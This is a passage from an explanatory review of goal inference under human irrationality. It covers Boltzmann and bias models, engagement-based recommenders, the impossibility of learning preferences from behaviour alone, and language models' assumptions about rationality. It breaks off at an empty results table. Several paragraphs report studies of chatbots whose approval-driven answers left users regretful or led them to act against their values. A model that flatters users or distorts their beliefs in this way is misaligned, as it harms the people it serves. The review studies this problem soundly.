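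The method assumes that people search for a plan only up to a limit, which varies at random. They then carry out the partial plan and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The algorithm starts with many guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. After every move, it extends the plans just far enough to predict that move and gives less weight to the guesses that were wrong. In the maze, the algorithm drops the red gem as a likely goal when the player walks past its door, and strongly favours the blue gem when the player unlocks the first door on the way to it.

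The Boltzmann model handles such behaviour poorly because it places the randomness in each action, not in the planning. When a player turns back to fetch a forgotten key, the model can treat this as a few random steps and still infer that the player wants the wrong gem.

In a small pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal at various points along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The new method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgments, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann version. The researchers also tested the method on paths from five human players. Three quarters of the way along a path, the goal the method ranked most likely was correct 79 percent of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73 percent in a word-building game, which had five.

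The method needs a list of possible goals and treats each as an end in itself. It could infer from the beans that Alice wanted chilli, but not that she wanted it for her health.

### When a bias makes people easier to read

Irrational people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, often found this in their simulations, although they had expected the opposite. In one simulation, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars whether or not the driver likes to go fast, so their driving is no evidence of the speed they prefer. A short-sighted driver who likes speed leaves the road to overtake, while one who cares less about speed merges, so an observer can tell them apart.

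There were four possible reward functions, and the learner was told how far ahead the driver planned. The geometric mean of the probability it assigned to the true reward function was 50 percent when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44 percent for five steps, and 25 percent for seven, which is no better than guessing.

How often a person errs at random can show how strongly they prefer one option to another. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would always order the option she liked more, so her orders couldn't show how much more she liked it. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she orders salad 73 percent of the time if its utility is 1 higher than the burger's, and 95 percent of the time if it is 3 higher.

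Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. With enough data, seven of the eight revealed more about goals than rational behaviour did, at least at some levels of severity. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses.

The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model of the bias. When the learner treated systematic biases as Boltzmann noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they never considered a large one farther away. A learner that assumes they compared the two will conclude that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one, and more choices of the same kind will make it more confident.

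The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner that confused one form of short-sightedness with another. An assistant could therefore benefit from knowing that Alice overvalues the next hour, even if its estimate of k is poor. But it can't infer this bias from her behaviour alone.

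The researchers used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Real people also have several biases at once, so the size of these effects may not carry over to them.

### When more use means less benefit

Social media and video platforms often infer what people want from engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

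In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. If it does, the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average. Once it loses interest, items are worth nothing, and with each one the user gives up W, the value of what they could be doing instead.

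A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, the user would like to leave but keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, at a cost of W each. Adding the phases together gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can predict all this, so the user stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results look like this:

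| Content | p | q | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the user looks at 14 items but benefits seven times as much in one case as in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user gets no benefit, and then the user suddenly quits. Platforms in this model aim only to make users happy, so the harm comes from misreading what people do.

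However, moreishness isn't always bad. If moreishness and value increase together, the user's benefit can first rise and then fall as moreishness increases. Kleinberg and colleagues think some content is like a bowl of salad, which a host can safely refill.

The model is a reason to look for evidence other than engagement. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines people's choices with the ratings they give afterwards. It assumes that both depend on an item's enrichment (lasting value) and temptation (immediate appeal), but that ratings give more weight to enrichment. For example, suppose a viewer's rating reflects only enrichment, while their choice weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75. If a sitcom has a rating of 4 and a choice score of 5.5, its temptation is (5.5 − 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 6.

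Recommending the most enriching item often doesn't work, because people may not choose it. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their system therefore recommends the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, taking into account the chance that the person does something else. For Alice, this might mean suggesting a decent chicken wrap on an evening when she would ignore a suggested salad and order a burger.

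In simulations, including one based on real film ratings, the system did better than simpler systems. But the researchers had to simulate which films people chose, and they assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. So the results show that the method works if its assumptions hold, but not that it can measure real temptation.

### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

Recent field studies suggest that engagement differs from what people say they want, but more for some kinds of content than others. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm selected, but they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The algorithm also amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile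 to the other political side. Engagement was therefore a partial guide to what users wanted, and a poor one for the posts most likely to provoke them.

Temptation is only one explanation for such a gap. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large field experiment on Facebook that prompted people to choose actively which news outlets to follow. Afterwards, the outlets they followed matched their stated preferences more closely. Some of the earlier mismatch may therefore have come from inertia rather than temptation, as when someone followed a newspaper years ago and never got round to removing it.

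Other experiments let people tell a recommender what they want. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd were more satisfied with recommendations they could steer in ordinary language. They liked 16 percent of the films, compared with 14 percent from a system based on engagement, which was not a statistically significant difference. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that encourages people to reflect on their preferences while browsing a social media feed. Its users spent 59 percent of their viewing time on the kinds of content they had asked to see more of, compared with 21 percent for a baseline group. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't significant, so it isn't clear that getting more of what they asked for made them feel better off.

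Chatbots trained on users' approval face a similar problem. *RLHS* (2025) compares language models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that takes simulated consequences into account. Users were more satisfied at first with the models trained on immediate feedback, but they rated those models lower in hindsight, benefited less from them and had more regret.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for the potential to distort a person's beliefs or values, or to lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

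In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values. For example, some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer, and they note that the high ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

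### Is it paternalistic to call a choice a temptation?

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Alice could reasonably object that the part of her that enjoys burgers is as much her as the part that makes plans. If an assistant treated every choice it disapproved of as a temptation, it would replace her values with its own. Sharma and colleagues warn that this can disempower people even when the assistant means well.

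But taking every choice at face value isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever desire was strongest at the time. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that recommender systems rely on behaviour that is a poor guide to which desires people want to act on. An assistant can avoid imposing its own values by looking for evidence that the person sees the choice as a lapse.

One kind of evidence is precommitment, which means restricting one's own future choices. *Recommended Selves* cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who offered people limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks of the study. Someone who thought all their phone use was worthwhile would have little reason to do this.

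Precommitment is still ambiguous. The grocery experiment in Chicago and Los Angeles suggested that people who would resist temptation anyway may give up an option just to avoid the effort of resisting. Others may do it to please a partner or a doctor. Naive planners won't restrict themselves because they don't expect to be tempted, so an assistant can't conclude that someone who doesn't precommit is happy with their choices.

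Regret is another sign, but it is harder to interpret. By breakfast, the pleasure of last night's burger is over and Alice has indigestion, so she may judge the choice too harshly. People also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly. Some never regret decisions that harmed them. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them kept believing them. The study could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so it may have missed people who changed their minds later.

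The evidence is stronger if the person makes the same judgement repeatedly, in calm moments and after experiencing its drawbacks. If Alice tells her assistant to refuse her burgers, and renews the instruction after a month in which it has refused her several, the assistant has good reason to treat her late-night requests as temptation. If she cancels the instruction just after lunch, when she isn't hungry, temptation becomes a much less likely explanation.

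## The assumptions that goal inference cannot do without

The model by Evans and colleagues can infer that a daily smoker wants to quit, but only because the model is built to allow for people overvaluing immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't discover such biases from observations alone, however many it has. Behaviour alone is compatible with any goals, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The learner also needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake.

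### Four explanations for a cigarette

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person's planner and reward function together produce their behaviour:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

The observer sees only the person's behavior. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows how the world works and exactly what the person would do in every situation. More data can't help this observer, because it can already predict everything the person does.

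"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. The one-line proof is that any reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that always produces that behaviour, whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a woman smokes every day and tells her friends that she wants to quit. Here are four explanations for her smoking, with invented numbers. Not smoking is always worth 0.

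| Explanation | Cigarette now | Effect on health later | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 2 | −5 | Counts the future at a quarter and picks the higher score |
| Content | 6 | −5 | Counts the future in full and picks the higher score |
| Reversed | −2 | 5 | Counts the future at a quarter and picks the lower score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes regardless of what she wants |

A cigarette scores 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 if she is tempted and 6 − 5 = 1 if she is content. Both scores are above 0, so she smokes in either case. In the reversed explanation, a cigarette scores −2 + 1.25 = −0.75, and she smokes because that is the worse option.

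All four explanations predict the same smoking, but they imply very different help. An assistant should help the tempted smoker quit, because each cigarette leaves her 3 worse off overall. It should leave the content smoker alone. It should keep the reversed smoker supplied, because each cigarette is worth 3 to her in the long run. Nothing it does matters to the indifferent smoker.

Her statement that she wants to quit doesn't show which kind of smoker she is, because speaking is behaviour too. The tempted smoker may say it because it is true, the content smoker because it pleases her friends, and the reversed smoker because she hates saying it.

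An assistant that makes no further assumptions can't even rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. They see their result as a case of David Hume's principle that facts about how things are never imply how they ought to be.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

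Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations available include a planner that picks the worst option and one that ignores what the woman wants, though both seem contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

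Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker would do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour become such a program when combined with a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. Together, the planner and reward function therefore cannot be much shorter than a million bits.

Absurd explanations come very close to this limit. The indifferent smoker's planner is just the million-bit program, and her reward function is zero everywhere. A second explanation gives her one point for whatever she actually does in each situation and none for anything else, with a planner that always picks the action that scores highest. A third takes a point away for whatever she does, with a planner that always picks the action that scores lowest. If each explanation needs 100 bits beyond the program itself, its total length is 1,000,100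 bits.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how mistaken each of her choices is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would include many such details. If these details took another 50,000 bits, a preference for short programs would overwhelmingly favour the absurd explanations.

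The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, because adding or removing a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few bits. A preference for simpler explanations therefore does not rule it out, although an assistant that acted on it would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

The argument depends on the programming language. If a language were designed so that "0" stood for the sensible explanation, that explanation would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or reversing a sign, take little code. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but defining "reasonable" in general is an open problem. Designing a language to favour the sensible explanation would require already knowing that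 explanation.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem. If someone found a short rule for identifying mistakes from behaviour, this part of the argument would fail, but the reversed explanation would still be about as simple as the true one.

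Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones makes little difference, because the absurd explanations can run almost as fast as a program that just reproduces the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but mixtures of them would still qualify. For example, the smoker could be indifferent on weekdays and collect points at weekends.

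Stuart Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, has questioned whether the result matters in practice. He argues that it would have been ridiculous to suggest that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and failed, when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees, but says that he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and failed. An observer can tell the two cases apart by the prize money and the opponent, but only if it already knows what such things usually mean to people.

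Looking inside a person's head might reveal more about their goals than watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in the game. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. An observer who could read how her brain made the decision could see whether she relied on the cards or on her opponent's confidence. But the observer would first have to work out which parts of her brain represented the cards, and that requires assumptions too.

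### Unlimited data and the error model

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of how a person would respond to any series of experiences. The AI has to use this table to work out what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers even this version wide open.

With such a table, an AI could imitate the smoker perfectly, including her smoking. To do better for her than she does on her own, it would need to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to drop. It can learn this only from a model of her errors, so Christiano regards the error model as the main part of the task. He suspects that writing one is no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

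Machine learning can't easily fill the gap, because researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts, and the four explanations of the smoker predict equally well. Better predictions would help an AI mimic a person more closely, but they wouldn't show which of the predicted actions are mistakes.

Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow tasks where people act more or less rationally, such as driving. He doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. Alice's dinners are somewhere in between. Her assistant needs to know what mistakes people make about food, but it doesn't need a theory of all human error.

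### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Researchers have proposed several inductive biases that exclude the absurd explanations, but each of them fails for some people or tasks.

Most methods assume that people are close to optimal. This assumption rules out the reversed and indifferent smokers but favours the content one, because it treats a daily mistake as a preference. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but a learner that assumes all errors are random can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier than they did or even later. A learner that assumes the wrong bias can do worse. If it assumes impatience, it may infer that the student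 enjoys writing through the night.

A learner can also assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so that it doesn't need a different kind of irrationality to explain each action. In a podcast interview with Filan, Rohin Shah said he couldn't define this assumption formally. A single planner could contain a separate rule for every situation, so the assumption has to mean that one reasonably simple planner covers them all. The assumption doesn't rule out the reversed smoker, because someone could consistently choose the worst option. It also fails when people plan differently in different areas of life, as an accountant might if she plans carefully for her clients but ignores the long-term effects of her smoking.

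Knowing some of a person's goals helps to rule out the reversed explanation. If the smoker is running for a train, she almost certainly wants to catch it, so how she goes about it is evidence of how she plans. Filan pointed out that experimenters can create known goals by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of a prize, so in theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one. But people tend to overweight small probabilities, so this may not hold in practice. Even if the smoker is always late for trains, the cause may be unrelated to why she smokes.

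Another assumption is that thinking takes time and effort. Someone who loses a chess game probably wanted to win but couldn't find better moves, so a learner shouldn't infer that they like losing. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ambitious version, in which behaviour that looks irrational now was the best use of limited thinking in some ancestral environment. They consider it extremely hard to apply and reject its premise that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The effort of thinking also explains little about the smoker, who already knows that cigarettes are bad for her.

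The smoker buys a lighter, leaves a warm office and stands in the rain, presumably all for one cigarette. A learner that assumes goals form chains of means and ends can rule out the explanation that each of these actions has a separate purpose. But the learner can't tell from this assumption whether the cigarette is a mistake, because relief from a craving is also an end. The assumption can also mislead the learner when something that began as a means has become an end.

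If goals usually persist, the smoker probably doesn't stop caring about her health whenever she lights a cigarette and start caring again when she puts it out. But goals sometimes do change, so a model of changing goals needs an assumption about how often. A learner that assumes they hardly ever change will treat a real change of mind as a long series of lapses, while one that assumes they change easily will treat each lapse as a change of mind.

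Armstrong and Mindermann look to people's judgements of one another's mistakes. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. If the smoker, her friends and her doctor all call her smoking a mistake, a learner that trusts such judgements can conclude that she is tempted.

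But these judgements are not entirely consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choice under risk. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. People also tend to overlook their own biases, so the smoker may describe herself less reliably than she describes her sister.

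### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn a person's biases if it started with only a few of these assumptions. Their planner was a neural network that took in a map and a reward function and predicted how a person would move around the map. They could adjust the network, the rewards or both until the predictions matched the observed behaviour.

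They tried two methods, and both assumed that a person always uses the same planner. The first also assumed that some goals are known. It trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then kept the network fixed while inferring the rewards in another 1,000. The second also assumed that people are close to optimal. It trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples with unknown rewards.

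The simulated people moved around grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or impatient in either the naive or the sophisticated way. Each of these six types also had a version that made random errors. The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred and measuring what percentage of the greatest possible true reward this plan earned. The table gives the averages.

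| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the planner from known goals | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that learns planner and goals together | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

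On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either of the standard ones. But a neural network only approximates planning, which introduces errors. When people made no random errors, an exact calculation scored 96 percent, even though it ignored the biases that five of the six types had. Both learned planners scored 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

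That conclusion doesn't hold for people who made random errors, because the exact calculation did far worse than the learned planners in those cases. An exact calculation that allowed for such errors might have done better, but the comparison didn't include one. The test was also easy, because a method could often score well just by finding the best square on the map.

One version learned the planner and the rewards together without first imitating perfect planners. Acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 3 percent of the possible reward, but it was the best at predicting what people would do when the walls of the maze moved. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 percent of moves correctly, compared with 64 percent for the version that first imitated perfect planners. As Christiano's argument implies, a model can predict behaviour well and still be useless as a guide to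 what the person wants.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models with known intended preferences. Estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than estimating only the preferences, or only the errors with preferences fixed at the intended ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' preferences differed from the intended ones. But a more flexible model of errors might explain the same choices, so better prediction alone can't settle the question.

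### How much small errors matter

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether a nearly correct one leads to nearly correct goals. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically and reached rather different conclusions.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic one covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering a car. For any set of observations, there is a possible person whose goals the learner gets badly wrong, even though the error in its model of their behaviour is arbitrarily small. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the learner observed, and they consider this unlikely to happen by chance.

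The optimistic result limits the average error in the inferred reward:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model measures how far its predicted probabilities differ from the person's real ones, and c is a positive constant that depends on the task. If a better model halves the error on the right, the limit on the left halves too. The result requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. But in their experiments with small grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, including when they derived a bias from the behaviour of real players.

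Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They argue that comparing the numbers in two reward functions, as Hong and colleagues do, doesn't show whether it is safe to act on one in place of the other. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change the ranking of plans. When the rewards are very small, reversing their signs also reverses the ranking, even though the numbers hardly change. Skalse and Abate therefore measure how differently two reward functions rank possible plans.

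By this measure, even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future can lead to a reward function very different from the true one, because some rewards cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose an action brings a pleasure of 900 today and a pain of 1,000 tomorrow. If the person weights tomorrow's pain at 0.90, the action is worth 900 − 900 = 0 to them. If they weight it at 0.91, the action is worth 900 − 910 = −10. A learner that assumes 0.90 when the true weight is 0.91 must explain the dislike of 10 some other way, and 10 may be more than everything else at stake. Larger pleasures and pains could make the error arbitrarily large.

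Small mistakes about what the person's actions lead to can be just as damaging. But a mistake about the rationality parameter β does no harm by this measure, as Skalse and Abate had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If Alice chose according to the Boltzmann formula, her assistant could rank her options correctly without knowing how often she picks a worse one.

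These theorems show that nobody can guarantee good results for every possible reward function, but not that bad results are common. Few people face choices between enormous pleasures and pains that almost exactly cancel. Skalse and Abate say that excluding reward functions with this feature might avoid some of the problem, provided the true one isn't excluded too. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did well, which also suggests that typical errors are milder than the theorems' worst cases. An assistant with a rough model of Alice will therefore often be right about her, but it can't deduce from the model's accuracy how far to trust its conclusions.

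### Can language models supply the assumptions?

People often write about what others want and the mistakes they make. Armstrong has argued that language models learn normative assumptions from this writing and can use them to infer goals from behaviour. He told GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, that Kasparov had made a poor move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

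A handful of prompts can't show how reliable such judgements are, but the argument is notable because Armstrong also helped prove the impossibility result. The theorem still holds, because the assumptions come from other people's writing and not from Kasparov's moves. Armstrong adds that a model may handle a phrase like "human flourishing" well in text without applying it as people would in unfamiliar situations. If another AI system tried to maximise whatever the model called flourishing, it might also find things that the model would call flourishing but people would not.

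People's shared assumptions can be wrong as well. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which gamble people would choose in nearly 10,000 problems. After reasoning step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. The correlation with that rule was 0.94 for its predictions but only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

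The models also had to infer preferences from choices. They ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings, which closely matched those of a model that assumes rational choice. So GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, and people also assume others are more rational than they are.

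This may not matter much for the smoker, because so many people have written about addiction that a language model will probably recognise hers. It matters more for mistakes that people rarely notice or write about.

Another experiment suggests that models can infer preferences without evidence. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, an open model, that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Since 12 of either currency is worth more than 11 of the other, this is no reason to think that people like Tenits better. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices. However, the prompt also said that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, which may have encouraged this bias.

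Much stronger models have since replaced those in both studies. *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* (Priyadarshini) reports a similar finding for strategic situations but gives no figures. Most tests of newer models have examined the models' own choices. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models follow the standard rules of rational choice more closely when they reason before answering. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and models pick their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either stuck to a single solution or did surprisingly badly.

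An assistant therefore shouldn't infer what Alice wants from what it would choose in her place, though it may still be able to predict her behaviour. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models and people make decisions by different mechanisms, but acknowledges that models have become better at predicting human behaviour.

Some researchers train models directly on human choices. The best known of these models is Centaur, which a team led by Marcel Binz built from Meta's language model Llama. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) reports that Centaur was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 kinds of experiment, and that it predicted behaviour better than every specialised model it was compared with. But the paper objects that Centaur models behaviour but not the thinking behind it. On a new task in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026),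 Centaur models performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models.

Even a perfect Centaur would only be a version of Christiano's table, able to predict when the smoker will light her next cigarette but not to separate her goals from her mistakes. A system called GeCCo may be more useful for separating them. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), GeCCo uses a language model to write theories of people's choices as readable programs, which predicted behaviour at least as well as Centaur. Such a program still depends on someone's assumptions about what counts as a mistake. But if one line discounted the smoker's future health and another gave the value of a cigarette, she could read both and say which was wrong.

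## Keeping up with goals that change

The more often an assistant expects goals to change, the more readily it will treat Alice's burgers as a change of mind rather than as lapses. It also has to distinguish lasting changes from the smaller updates people make during a conversation.

### Four things a new message can mean

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find a restaurant for Friday and then sends another message. If she mentions that one of her guests is vegan, her goal hasn't changed, so the assistant should add the detail and keep the rest. If she corrects the number of guests from four to six, it should replace the old number and keep everything else. If she asks it to book a table at the restaurant it found, that is a new task, but the date, the guests and the vegan meal still apply.

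Benchmarks for assistants use the word "intent" for the goal behind a request at one point in a conversation. All three messages concern Alice's intent for Friday, not a lasting change in what she cares about. If she gives up dieting, Friday's dinner may stay the same, but the change should affect what the assistant suggests for months. Lasting changes like this are the easiest to miss, because people rarely tell their assistant that their priorities have shifted.

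### Updating when goals can change

The Bayesian calculation for Alice's first four dinners couldn't detect a change of mind, but one extra step fixes this. Before each new piece of evidence, the assistant allows for the possibility that the goal has changed since the last one. With two possible goals, A and B, and a chance h of switching from either to the other, it calculates

P(A now) = (1 − h) × P(A before) + h × P(B before)

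and then applies Bayes' rule to the new evidence as usual. Statisticians call this kind of model a hidden Markov model.

Alice's goal is either A, eating better, or B, eating whatever tastes best. The assistant gives A a probability of 0.95 and assumes a 5 percent chance that her goal switches each turn. Alice then says that she is sick of lettuce and, a turn later, asks who does the best ribs in town. Suppose each remark is four times as likely if her goal is B. Before the first remark, the chance of a switch lowers the probability of A to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The remark then lowers it to 0.905 / (0.905 + 4 × 0.095), which is 0.70. Repeating both steps for the second remark lowers it to 0.35.

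The table compares this with two other assumptions about how often goals change.

| Belief that Alice wants to eat better | No change | 5% per turn | 30% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After the first remark | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After the second remark | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The learner that assumes no change still rates it slightly more likely than not that she wants to eat better. The more past evidence it has for a goal, the more new evidence it needs to revise its estimate. If its belief had started at 0.999, the same two remarks would have lowered it only to 0.98, and it would have taken five to reach an even chance. A learner that assumed a 5 percent chance of change would have gone from 0.999 to 0.49 after two remarks.

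The learner in the last column makes the opposite mistake. It would favor a new goal after one complaint about lettuce, which could easily be a passing mood. Earlier evidence also loses its influence quickly. Even if Alice said nothing informative, the learner's belief in A would fall from 0.95 to 0.68 after one turn and to 0.53 after three.

The order of the four dinners now matters too. If there is a 5 percent chance that Alice's preference changes between evenings, the probability that she prefers salad is 0.39 after two salads followed by two burgers, and 0.61 after two burgers followed by two salads. The original calculation gave 0.50 for both orders.

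This assistant has only two goals on its list, so it has to treat a craving as either noise or a change of mind. It could add a third possibility, that Alice still wants to eat better but is tempted tonight, and assume that this state usually ends by morning. Several burgers in one evening would then be weak evidence about her goals next week, though someone would still have to choose the rates at which she moves between states.

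### Turning fixed tasks into conversations

Language-model assistants don't usually do this calculation explicitly, so researchers test whether they behave as if they were keeping up. For *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took tasks from existing benchmarks, whose answers a program can check, and built a conversation backwards from each one, so that the original task always comes last. In the earlier turns, the simulated user leaves out details, gives wrong ones that need correcting, and asks for related things.

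In one task, for example, the user ultimately wants to know how many female customers born before 1950 live in a particular district. They might begin by asking for a list of customers, give the wrong year, correct it, mention the district late, and finally ask for a count instead. Each conversation contains two late details, two corrections and two switches of task, which makes up to seven turns with the opening message.

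The researchers used 200 school mathematics problems, 100 database queries, 100 research questions that require searching documents, and 50 software repairs. They tested nine models, first with the whole task in one message and then with the conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six models solved in each case.

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Research | Software |
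|---|---|---|---|---|
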